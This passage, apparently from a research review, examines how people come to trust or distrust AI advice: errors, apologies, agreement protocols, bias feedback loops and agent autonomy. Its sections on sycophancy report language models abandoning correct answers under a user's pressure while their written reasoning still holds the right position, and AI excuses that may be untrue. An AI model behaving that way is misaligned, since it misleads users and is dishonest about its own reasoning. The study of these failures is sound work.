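People may also use agreement to decide whom to ask. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments in which participants chose between advisers they had already met. Participants who had feedback overwhelmingly chose an accurate adviser over an agreeable one. Without feedback, preferences varied widely from person to person. The advisers in these two lines of research were not presented as language models, so the results apply to AI only by analogy,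 but Lu and Yin's findings suggest that the analogy is fair.

### Seeing only part of the record

When laboratory experiments give feedback, participants usually learn whether the AI was right even if they rejected its advice. People don't have this advantage outside the laboratory, where what they learn depends on what they do with the advice.

Suppose someone gets 60% of answers right on their own and expects a new AI to get 70% right, a belief they hold as firmly as if it were based on four earlier answers. They use the AI only while they think it is more accurate than they are. If its first answer is wrong, their estimate drops to 2.8/5, or 56%, and they stop. If the AI is actually right 80% of the time, this will happen to one in five of these new users. If they had continued for another 20 questions, their estimate would have recovered to about 75% on average. Because they stopped,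 it stays at 56%, even if the developer later releases a version that is right 95% of the time.

A user who starts out too optimistic about the AI will keep using it and can discover its errors, but only by checking its answers. If the user is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the AI on 80, with independent errors, how accurate the AI seems depends heavily on the user's habits.

| How the user finds out about errors | Answers in the user's record | Apparently right | Apparent accuracy |
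|---|---|---|---|
| Checks 20 answers at random | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Checks only the answers they disagree with | 38 | 24 | 63% |
| Checks nothing, but a quarter of the errors come to light anyway | 100 | 95 | 95% |

The user in the last row assumes that an answer was right unless something went wrong. If the AI's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the errors this user sees in 100 answers will rise from five to ten, so the 20-point fall will look like a five-point fall. The user in the middle row checks only disagreements, where the AI is most likely to be wrong, so the AI looks worse than it is. This user also never discovers the six questions that both the user and the AI get wrong.

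Checking a few answers at random avoids both problems, but few people are likely to spend time checking answers that seem fine unless they have a reason to.

How much the user can learn also depends on the task. A programmer soon finds out if AI-written code won't run, and a driver finds out if the directions lead to the wrong street. Even then, the feedback may cover only part of the answer, because code with a security hole can still run. Jones and colleagues point out that advice about money, diet or careers may take much longer to prove right or wrong. When a job application fails, the applicant can't easily tell whether the AI's advice was to blame, because many other things affect the outcome. Some questions about history, politics or personal relationships never get a settled answer.

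Sometimes a decision prevents people from finding out whether it was right. Lu and Yin give the example of a college that rejects an applicant and so never learns how that student would have done. Suppose a model recommends admitting 40 applicants out of 100 and rejecting 60, and the college follows it. If 36 of the 40 do well, the model will appear to be 90% accurate. If only 36 of the 60 rejections were right, its accuracy across all 100 applicants is 72%. The college can't discover this, however many more rounds of admissions it runs, unless it admits some applicants the model would reject.

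## Errors, first impressions and recovery

Many researchers think that people overreact when they discover an AI has made a mistake, and abandon systems that would still have served them well. Some experiments support this and others don't, partly because researchers have meant different things by overreaction.

### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst and colleagues named the problem algorithm aversion in their 2015 paper, subtitled "People erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". In this sense, the term means choosing a worse alternative after seeing an algorithm make mistakes. Even people who had watched the algorithm beat the human showed the preference for human judgement described earlier, although their pay depended on whose forecasts they chose.

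The word "erroneously" separates aversion from a justified fall in trust. Someone who firmly believes that an AI is more accurate than they are should still prefer it after one error, so giving it up would be aversion. If they believe this only weakly, stopping can be sensible, even if the AI is better. To tell whether a fall in trust is aversion, researchers therefore also need to know what the person had reason to believe about the alternative, so it matters that some participants had seen the algorithm perform better.

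*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) defines algorithm aversion more broadly, as unwillingness to accept algorithms' advice or decisions, whether or not anyone has seen them fail. Participants judged answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them, and did not systematically favour the human answers. This doesn't contradict Dietvorst and colleagues, whose claim is about what people do after seeing an algorithm make mistakes.

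### Algorithm appreciation and starting expectations

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people gave more weight to advice in several estimation and forecasting tasks when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The preference was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement, and among professional forecasters.

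The simplest explanation for both findings is that people expect a lot from algorithms until they see one fail. But seeing an error doesn't always reverse people's preference for the algorithm. Logg and colleagues cite work from the 1990s in which people agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when it supposedly came from an "expert system", and still preferred the system after seeing it err.

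High expectations can explain why an error reduces trust in an algorithm more than trust in a human, but not why people end up preferring the human. Suppose someone expects an algorithm to be right 95% of the time and a human 75%, and holds each belief as firmly as if it rested on ten answers. One error each lowers the estimates to 86% and 68%. The algorithm's estimate falls further but remains higher, and will do so as long as the two records are the same. To rate the human higher when the records are the same, the person must hold the belief about the algorithm less firmly or treat its errors as stronger evidence.

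People might infer more from errors if they think of software as either working or broken. For example, a user might think a program has a 90% chance of working properly, in which case it is right 99% of the time, and a 10% chance of being faulty, in which case it is right half the time.

| What the user has seen | Chance that the program is faulty | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 94% |
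| One wrong answer | 85% | 57% |
| Then three right answers | 42% | 79% |
| Then five right answers in all | 15% | 91% |

A single error removes almost all of this user's trust, and a handful of right answers restores most of it. The user updates by Bayes' rule at each step, so any mistake lies in their initial assumptions about the AI model. A model that is wrong one time in ten may already be working as well as it ever will.

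*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) offers some evidence that people interpret machine errors differently from human ones. In four experiments, people generalised more widely from an AI's error than from a comparable human one, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and couldn't learn from mistakes. Expectations may also depend on how a machine behaves. *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when it messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 50 people in which errors made participants more suspicious of a humanoid robot, especially when it was an expressive conversation partner.

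People don't always judge machines more harshly, though. In *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, Qin, Zhou and Zhong found that 250 people reacted with stronger negative emotions to human errors than to AI errors, whether the error was minor or serious. This doesn't refute algorithm aversion, because people can be angrier at a person and still be more willing to replace a machine.

A bigger difficulty is that people often don't correct an AI's errors in the first place, and aversion can only begin once someone has recognised a mistake. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score and told them that either a human or an AI had awarded it. When the score was too harsh, the error that remained after the experts' corrections was 22% larger if they had been told it came from an AI.

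### Accuracy, explanations and the timing of errors

Patricia Kahr and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology tracked trust and reliance from case to case. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), participants estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI. Each person worked with either an accurate or an inaccurate model, with either human-like or more abstract explanations. A later paper with the same design, *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), measured reliance by asking participants for an estimate before and after the advice.

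Trust and reliance were both higher with the accurate model. Over the 20 cases, trust in the accurate model rose and reliance did not decline. Human-like explanations increased reliance only when the model was accurate.

In the next experiment, *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after seeing advice from an AI. The AI mostly performed well but made errors either early or late in the sequence.

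| | After early errors | After late errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Fell, then recovered quickly | Fell, then recovered quickly |
| Reliance | Fell, then recovered | No significant fall |

Kahr and colleagues interpret this as tolerance that builds up as a system performs well. A learner using Bayes' rule would show the same pattern, so it is not in itself a sign of bias. Suppose the person who starts at 85%, with the firmness of ten answers, sees the AI make one error in 14 cases. If the error comes third, their estimate falls by 6.7 points, from 87.5% to 80.8%. If it comes twelfth, their estimate falls by 4.2 points, from 92.9% to 88.6%, because it is based on more answers by then. After all 14 cases, the estimate is 89.6% either way.

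The result for reliance is weaker than it looks, because a significant fall in only one group does not show that the two groups' falls differ. Still, people reported less trust after a late error but followed the advice about as much as before, which is a reason for caution about using questionnaires to predict behaviour. In a student project at the Berlin University Alliance, trust scores also depended on timing and were higher after an early error than after a late one, but the weight people gave the advice did not differ significantly.

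Kahr's thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, also reports that some first experiences anchored people's behaviour and caused temporary over-reliance or under-reliance. It includes a two-week study and interviews with long-term users. People who knew a system well tolerated its errors better, though Kahr notes that this tolerance may not always be appropriate.

### How serious the error was

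Errors that lower a system's accuracy equally can have very different consequences. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine working as military operators looking for security risks or as moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw a simulated AI classify 14 images. In most groups, the AI made one error, flagging something harmless as dangerous, either first, last or at a random point. An earlier group of 117 people had rated how severe different mistakes were.

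Participants rated their trust once, after the last image, on a five-point scale. The average was 3.03 in the high-severity groups and 3.27 in the low-severity groups. It was 2.72 after a severe error on the last image and 3.35 after a minor one. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

This reaction can be reasonable. Suppose an AI gets 13 of 14 labels right, and each right label saves a moderator one minute. If the wrong label takes five minutes to fix, the AI saves eight minutes overall. If it takes an hour, the AI wastes 47 minutes, although its accuracy is the same. People who trust the AI less in the second case may still have estimated its accuracy correctly.

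The evidence on timing is weaker. Average trust was slightly higher when the error came first (3.11) than when it came last (3.01). Once Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no error, the interaction between timing and severity was no longer significant (p = .08). The significant differences between individual groups were all in the military setting, where trust after a late severe error was 0.85 points lower than after no error and 0.91 points lower than after a late minor error. The comparison that would isolate timing, between a severe error at the start and one at the end, is not among the significant differences listed. With 16 groups of about 23 people each, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

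The timing of the ratings is also a problem, because people who saw the error last rated the AI immediately afterwards, whereas those who saw it first had since watched 13 correct classifications. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a lasting loss of trust from a momentary one. It also didn't measure reliance. Some participants described regaining trust, including one who thought the tool was bad after the first image but ended up finding it surprisingly good.

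### The shape of recovery

*Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations* followed recovery more closely. Sixty-eight people read a language model's answers to 20 general-knowledge questions, including a wrong answer to the third, and rated their trust in the model and the reliability of its answers. Each participant had one of three aids meant to repair trust: a confidence score, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback.

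Trust dropped immediately and then recovered along a logarithmic curve. On such a curve, each doubling of the number of answers adds the same amount of trust, so trust rises as much between the first and second answers as between the eighth and sixteenth. Most of the recovery comes early, and the rest takes much longer.

An ideal learner's recovery from an error would also slow down over time, so a slowing recovery is not in itself evidence of a grudge. If the learner's starting belief has the weight of ten answers, an error on the third question leaves the estimate 7.7 points lower than a right answer would have. The gap is still 5 points after the tenth question and 3.3 after the twentieth. It keeps shrinking but never quite disappears, because the error remains part of the record. The participants' comments about lasting distrust fit this pattern as well as they fit an overreaction. The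 published conclusion that early errors "may irrevocably damage" trust calibration goes well beyond the evidence, which covers 17 further questions during which trust was recovering.

The three aids did not differ in how well they restored trust. Every participant had one of them, so the comparison can't show whether all three helped equally or none helped. With fewer than 25 people per aid, it could also have missed a moderate difference.

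### Apologies, explanations and updates

In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) did include a group with no repair message. They also studied a harder situation, in which users can't judge many of the AI's answers. Half of their 300 participants checked an AI's labels for animals and half checked its labels for shapes. Familiar items, such as dogs and circles, alternated with rare animals or invented shapes. Nobody received feedback. Participants judged the labels of familiar animals correctly 90% of the time and those of familiar shapes almost always, but they were at chance on the unfamiliar items.

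Participants couldn't check the AI's labels for unfamiliar items, so they judged them by how it did on familiar ones. The odds of accepting a label for an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high when the AI had just labelled a familiar item correctly. Judging this way helps people if the AI is about equally good at both kinds of item, but misleads them otherwise.

The AI's accuracy was 80% for the first ten items, 20% for the next ten and 80% again for the last ten. Before the last ten, participants saw an apology, a denial of blame, a promise to do better, a notice that developers had updated the model, or no message. The AI then performed the same for every group, but trust ended highest in the group that saw the update notice. Their trust was about 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale than that of the group with no message, and higher than it had been before accuracy dropped.

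The paper also counts apology among the effective strategies, but apology significantly outperformed only denial, which did worst. The estimates imply that an apology raised trust by roughly 0.3 points compared with no message, but the standard error was nearly 0.2, so the difference is too uncertain to count as a benefit.

The update notice may have worked because it gave people a reason to disregard the old errors. Someone who counted all 30 answers would estimate the AI's accuracy at 60%, while someone who believed a new model had replaced the old one would count only the last ten and estimate 80%. The AI really had improved by the time the notice appeared. The experiment did not test the notice on an AI that was still wrong most of the time, where any extra trust would be a mistake.

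Sun and Cryder (2020), in *To Err is Human, To Correct is Algorithmic*, also found that people trust technical fixes. When a human and an algorithm had made similar errors and both had since made corrections, people trusted the algorithm more. One of the studies had 761 participants, but they only read about imaginary situations.

Apologies look no more effective when researchers measure reliance. OwnYourAI's summary of *Apologizing artificial intelligence* describes two studies in which an AI or a human expert gave several accurate estimates and then made a conspicuous error. Participants estimated weights, an objective task, or rated attractiveness, a subjective one. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore confidence in its advice or reliance on it. After an error and an apology, weight of advice, the measure of reliance, fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human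 expert, while the fall in confidence did not differ significantly between them.

The researchers conclude that people forgive AI less, but the larger fall in the AI's weight could reflect a higher starting point. If people had initially given the AI a weight of 0.80 and the human 0.69, both would have ended at 0.35, and people would have treated the AI no worse than the human after the error. To be unforgiving in Dietvorst and colleagues' sense, people would have to end up relying less on the AI than on a human who was no better.

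When a task had a right answer, reliance recovered more if the AI's apology blamed missing information than if it blamed a limitation of the tool. Either explanation could help a user work out where the AI is likely to fail, so information alone doesn't explain the difference. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, 193 people made 40 investment choices with an AI's advice. Apologies in which the agent blamed itself worked better when it was human-like, while those that blamed outside causes worked better when it was machine-like. People may assume that a machine's abilities are fixed and so take an admitted limitation as confirmation that the error will recur.

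An excuse can restore reliance without making the AI any more accurate, and the excuse may be untrue. An explanation is more useful if it helps people predict the next error. TU Dortmund reports an experiment with 261 people in which a conversational AI failed and then either used human-like repair, such as an apology, or explained its output. The two approaches restored stated trust about equally, but significantly more people kept using the AI after an explanation. The usage rate doesn't show whether they were right to continue, because that depends on how good the AI was. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people comparing chatbot apologies also generally preferred those that explained the mistake, but this doesn't show that they would rely on the chatbot afterwards.

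Repair messages also have limits when errors continue. *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (Wadley, 2023) describes an experiment with 240 people in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after a robot made three mistakes. By the third mistake, a person has good evidence that the robot's earlier promises were unreliable.

### Is trust slow to build and quick to lose?

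The common claim that trust builds slowly does not fit AI well. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, most people adopted the AI's answer before it had any record. It is partly true that trust is lost quickly. Trust often drops after a single error, but in the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, it dropped by only about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale when the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, even though participants could recognise its mistakes on half the items.

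Some asymmetry is also rational under the Bayesian rule. For someone who expects an AI to be right 95% of the time, a failure should change the estimate 19 times as much as a success. To show that people lose trust too quickly, researchers would have to find a larger imbalance. *Learning to Trust* reports weak evidence of one with the overconfident AI, where errors affected baseline trust about 1.6 times as much as their surprise value alone would justify. But people's sensitivity to the confidence score changed more after right answers, so they did not overweight failures in general. Biswas and colleagues found that people's updates were too small on average.

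Order effects are a cleaner test. If an AI's accuracy is fixed, 13 right answers and one wrong one are the same evidence in any order, so a rational person should end with the same belief. If the accuracy may have changed, recent answers should count for more. If each answer counts 10% less than the one after it, a person who relied only on the record would put the AI's accuracy at 97% when the error came first of 14, and at 87% when it came last. So trusting the AI less after a late error than after an early one is a mistake only if its accuracy cannot have changed.

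A lasting penalty for an early error is harder to justify, because neither assumption is a reason to give the first answer more weight than the fourteenth once the person has seen both. The Eindhoven experiment on timing found little sign of such a penalty, since trust and reliance both recovered after early errors.

However, those participants had to keep looking at the AI's advice. Ordinary users can stop using an AI after an early error and miss the later answers that would have restored their trust. Experiments that require people to continue therefore probably make recovery look easier than it is.

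## Back-and-forth on a single problem

Most of the experiments so far gave people one AI answer per problem. In a conversation, people can also question that answer and supply facts the AI didn't have. Jones and colleagues found that conversations changed more minds than hints alone did, but that is useful only if people end up with better answers.

### When exchange should help

Exchanging messages should help when each side has information the other lacks and each message reveals some of it. Suppose a patient's chance of returning to hospital depends on two facts. A warning sign in test results that only the AI has adds two-thirds to the chance. Skipping medication, which only the doctor knows about, adds one-third. Half of all patients have the warning sign and, independently, half skip their medication.

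| Warning sign | Skips medication | AI's first estimate | Doctor's estimate alone | Estimate after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 83% | 67% | 100% |
| Yes | No | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| No | Yes | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| No | No | 17% | 33% | 0% |

For the patient in the first row, the AI starts with 83%, because it has to average over patients who do and don't skip their medication. The doctor would have said 67% on her own. But she knows that the AI only gives 83% when it has found the warning sign, so she now knows both facts and answers 100%. The AI can infer from her answer that the patient skips medication, and it moves to 100% too. They agree after two messages, although neither has mentioned the warning sign or the skipped medication.

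The final estimate is higher than either of the first two. The doctor's weight of advice is 2, because she moved twice the distance between her first estimate and the AI's. A person who always settles between their own estimate and the AI's, as most of the credit raters did, would not reach the doctor's final estimate.

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson uses the formula behind this example to show that even rough agreement can require messages in both directions. He starts from a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two people begin with the same beliefs, then see different evidence and update rationally. Once each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the two estimates must be equal, even if neither knows what evidence the other has seen.

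Aumann's theorem doesn't limit how long the conversation might take. Aaronson proved that two such people will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

1 ÷ (δ × ε²) messages

They need at most 64 messages to come within 25 percentage points of each other with 75% probability, and at most 1,000 to come within 10 points with 90% probability. These limits don't depend on how much each of them knows. They exist because, while the probability that their estimates differ by more than ε is at least δ, each message cuts the expected squared error by more than δε². That error starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0, so only a limited number of messages can reduce it by that much.

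### Replacing perfect rationality with calibration

Nobody can update perfectly on everything they know, so *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) requires much less. In its setup, a doctor and a model discuss a new case each day until their estimates are close, and then learn the outcome. Each side's replies must satisfy a condition called conversation calibration. For example, among cases where the doctor's last estimate was 40% and the model replied with 70%, about 70% must turn out positive.

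If both satisfy this condition closely enough, they come within ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of days, after at most

2 ÷ (δ × ε²) rounds

The factor of 2 allows for small calibration errors, and without those errors the limit is the same as Aaronson's. The final estimates are also more accurate on average than either party's first estimates, and the guaranteed improvement is larger for longer conversations.

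The researchers also show how to turn any prediction model into one that meets the condition. In the worst case, their method needs a number of days on the order of 1 ÷ (ε⁶ × δ³). With ε and δ both at 25%, that is about 260,000 days, give or take a constant factor. A real model might need far fewer, but the guarantee can require a lot of feedback. The doctor's half of the condition is harder to meet because nobody can reprogram her. If she moves her estimate to 90% whenever the model argues fluently, and only 60% of those cases turn out positive, she isn't calibrated and the guarantee fails.

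### What real conversations lack

Aaronson gives an example of how far people are from the ideal. Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him she puts it at 90%. If both were rational in Aumann's sense, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, but few people expect to change someone's mind that much by stating an opinion.

Real people start from different beliefs, understand the same words differently, and sometimes argue to win. A chatbot user who reads "you're probably right" also can't tell whether the model has evidence for the user's view or has only changed its answer to match. The doctor in the example, by contrast, could learn from the figure of 83% because she knew what would have made the AI give it.

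Even when two sides reason ideally and agree, they can fail to use everything they know. Suppose a drug is dangerous if two test results differ and safe if they match. The AI has one result, the doctor has the other, and each result is equally likely to be positive or negative. Both put the danger at 50%, so they agree and have no reason to continue. If they had exchanged their results instead of their estimates, they would have known whether the drug was dangerous. This is a reason to ask an AI for its evidence as well as its conclusion.

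### When the AI returns the user's own opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user seems to believe, at the expense of accuracy. It makes the model's agreement weaker evidence that the user is right. Suppose a user is 60% sure of an answer to a two-option question, and a model whose own answers are right 80% of the time agrees. If the model reached its answer independently, the user should now be 86% sure. If it switches to the user's answer in half of the cases where it would have disagreed, the user should be only 69% sure. If it always agrees, the user should stay at 60%. A user who assumes the model is independent will go to 86% in all three cases, and higher still if the model agrees when asked again.

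*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that even an unbiased user can become more confident without getting closer to the truth. In its analysis, a user states a hypothesis and the AI replies with examples chosen to fit it. If the user treats these examples as a fair sample and updates by Bayes' rule, they become steadily more confident in the hypothesis. But the examples would have fitted whether or not the hypothesis was true, so they are not evidence for it.

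In one experiment, 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. Over three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence and received another set from an AI. The real rule was that all the numbers are even, but many other rules fit 2-4-6, such as "goes up by two". The set 8-10-12 fits both of these rules, so someone who has guessed "goes up by two" learns almost nothing from seeing it.

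Participants did best when the AI presented random sets of even numbers regardless of their guess, with 29.5% finding the rule. Only 14.1% found it when the AI chose examples to refute their guess. With an unmodified GPT-5.1, 5.9% did, close to the 8.4% with an AI instructed to choose examples that fitted the guess. Those two AIs also inflated people's confidence to a similar degree. An AI instructed to praise participants, with no instructions about examples, led to a slightly higher success rate of 11.8%, so the harm seems to come less from flattery than from examples that couldn't have proved the user wrong.

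### How long models hold out

A model may start with an independent answer and drop it as the conversation goes on. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this by having a second language model play a mistaken user who wouldn't give up. The simulated user answered each reply with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. The test used 100 questions that assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and 100 that assumed a stereotype. The researchers counted a collapse when the model asserted the user's claim as its own view, without qualification.

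| Model | False assumption: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false assumptions include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model failed to give the correct position from its first reply. Another model judged the replies, and its verdicts matched a human's in 88 of the 100 cases the researchers checked.

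Some of the models produce written reasoning that the researchers could read. In 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, depending on the model, this reasoning still contained the correct position when the model abandoned it in its reply. Winning such an argument reflects the user's persistence and isn't evidence that the user is right.

Few people argue like this simulated user. *FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival test, describes the SPINE conversations as near-continuous cross-examination. Anthropic studied real conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, and an automatic classifier found sycophancy in only 9% of them. But the rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in conversations about spirituality, according to an extract that Willison (2026) quotes. People seldom find out whether advice in these areas was right, so they have little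 to judge it by except the model's agreement.

A long history with a user may also make a model less independent. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) describes tests in which models answered new questions with access to two weeks of conversations from each of 38 real users. The added context often made the answers more sycophantic. Explanations of political topics leaned further towards the user's views only when the model could infer those views.

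### Learning a bias from an AI

A sycophantic AI repeats the user's opinion back to them. An AI can also learn a bias from one group of people and pass it on to another. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. The experiments used repeated trials rather than conversations, but they show how errors can grow as they pass between people and machines.

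In the main experiment, 50 people looked at 100 groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these judgements, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups. A network can amplify a bias this way because the most common label is the safest guess when labels are noisy. When the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time.

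Next, 50 new people did the task alone and then with the network. On each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% at baseline to 56.3% with the network (d = 0.84, conventionally a large effect). It rose from 50.7% in the first block of these trials to 61.4% in the last, so the bias grew with exposure.

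Other groups of 50 saw answers from people. These human partners answered "more sad" about 55% of the time, a smaller bias than the network's, so a difference between the groups could come from the kind of partner, the size of its bias, or both. In two further groups, the researchers misled participants about whose answers they were seeing, which helps separate the two effects.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Change in "more sad" answers from baseline |
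|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | +6.4 points |
| AI | Person | +3.9 points |
| People | AI | +2.5 points |
| People | Person | +0.9 points (not significant) |

Both the answers and the label affected how the bias grew. Participants also changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI, compared with 11% of disagreements with partners they knew were human. They had some reason to follow the network, since it was right slightly more often than the people who had supplied its training data (66% against 63%).

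The same process can improve judgement. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots was travelling to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 percentage points to 13.5. An algorithm that overestimated the share by about 25 points raised their estimates by about two points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the researchers measured an equally strong influence from both. People may therefore fail to notice that they have picked up an AI's bias.

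Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but their main experiment completed only one cycle. They didn't train a new network on the responses of the people who had become more biased, so it remains unknown whether the bias would keep growing or level off. They also leave open how long the effect lasts.

### Explanations in conversation

People might protect themselves by questioning the AI about its reasons. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people. They judged each of ten loan applications before and after seeing a prediction from an AI that was right on seven of them. One group got no explanations. The others could explore the reasons for each prediction through a dashboard or one of three chat interfaces. Two of the chats used fixed menus, and the third let people ask a language model any question.

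| How people explored the reasons | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Menu chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Menu chat about the person's own criteria | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| Language-model chat | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

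People who could talk to the language model spent almost three times as long as those without explanations, and when the AI was wrong, they kept only 11% of their right answers, compared with 57%. These self-reliance scores are imprecise because the AI made only three errors, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and every group did worse on average than the AI alone.

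He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. Of the groups that received explanations, the one with the language model was the worst at identifying which features of an application mattered most to the AI. The conversations were also unlikely to help much because the explanations mostly added detail from the same source, though their description of how the AI had reached its prediction might expose a mistake to someone who knows about lending. The AI's prediction for the applicant stayed the same whatever the person knew, so information could pass only from the AI to the person.

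In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) designed a system in which people and an AI can influence each other. Participants, all of whom had been admitted to a graduate programme, predicted applicants' chances of admission. They first said how much each aspect of an application, such as academic record or research ability, should count. The system then picked out the aspects on which they and the AI disagreed, discussed the evidence with them, and could revise its own view. The researchers chose borderline cases on which people and the AI were each right only about 50% to 55% of the time.

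In this exploratory study, participants made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately when they deliberated with it than when they used an ordinary AI that explained its advice. However, the two systems differed in several ways, so having to set out their reasons may have helped participants more than the discussion did. The results also come from cases where neither the person nor the AI had much of an advantage, and Ma and colleagues think deliberation may be unnecessary when one of them is already very good.

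### A tournament with real stakes

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) watched 23 experienced quiz players work with AI over several rounds. The players formed nine teams and played 24 games with 16 AI agents built by other participants. Before each round, teams chose two agents, which they knew only by nickname. The questions were designed to exploit known weaknesses of both people and AI systems.

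On some questions, any player or agent could buzz in and answer alone, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game, so leaving it on meant delegating to it without seeing its answer. Teams muted agents less when the agents had recently been accurate, and more on topics where the agents were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have if they had left their agents on, and those eight got 79% of the greatest possible gain. The ninth team, which was strong, muted its agents too readily.

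About 73% of mutes came later than the best moment, which the researchers worked out with full knowledge of the questions and the agents' answers. A team has to see an agent fail before it has reason to mute it, so even an ideal learner would often be late by this standard, and late mutes don't necessarily show over-reliance. The 18% of mutes that came early were almost ten questions too soon on average and may have been the more harmful mistake.

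On the other questions, teams agreed on an answer, saw both agents' answers with explanations, and then discussed what to submit. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final ones 81.7%. A randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time, and at least one of the two was right 77.6% of the time, so the teams did better than if they had always known which agent to follow. Sometimes they reached a right answer that neither they nor the agents had given at first.

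Teams also got better at choosing between agents. When the agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. The themes changed from round to round, which could explain part of the rise, but Gor and colleagues found the clearest improvement on the hardest questions. Conditions were good for learning, since teams saw results quickly and could compare several agents. Decisions based on the agents' stated confidence were right only 52.3% of the time.

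When a team's first answer was wrong and one agent gave the same wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a right answer in 64.5% of cases, compared with 3.9% overall. The researchers call this confirmation bias. It might also be that trusting a shared answer is a sensible policy that fails on certain questions, because two matching answers to an open question are usually good evidence. To tell which, we would need to know how often teams were right when an agent agreed with them. The agents, which weren't flattering the teams, had probably made the same mistake, as is likely to happen fairly often on questions written to mislead.

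### What makes another round worthwhile

Another round of conversation is useful to the extent that the AI's reply depends on what is true and not only on what the user has said. Suppose a model is right on 80% of two-option questions, and a user who knows nothing about the subject asks, "Are you sure?" The model changes its answer 90% of the time if it was wrong, but also 60% of the time if it was right. When it keeps its answer, that answer is 94% likely to be right, so asking was useful. When it changes its answer, the original is still 73% likely to be right, and the user would do better to stick with it. If the model changed its answer equally often whether it was right or wrong, the user would learn nothing from its reply.

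Users can't tell from the conversation alone whether their own AI's concessions are justified, because a justified concession and an empty one read much the same. They need to see how some of the arguments turned out. The quiz teams got this feedback, as do the doctor and the model that Collina and colleagues imagine. Without it, a user can have a hundred conversations that end in agreement and still not know how reliable those agreements are.

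## What changes over months of use

The quiz teams found out within minutes whether an agent had been right. People who use AI systems over months seldom get such clear feedback, so researchers have to infer from users' behavior what they have learned, and AI companies hold most of the records of that behavior.

The most detailed published records cover Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. By default it asked for approval before each action, but users could let it act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people who signed up after 19 September 2025 used the agent as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent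 more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent).

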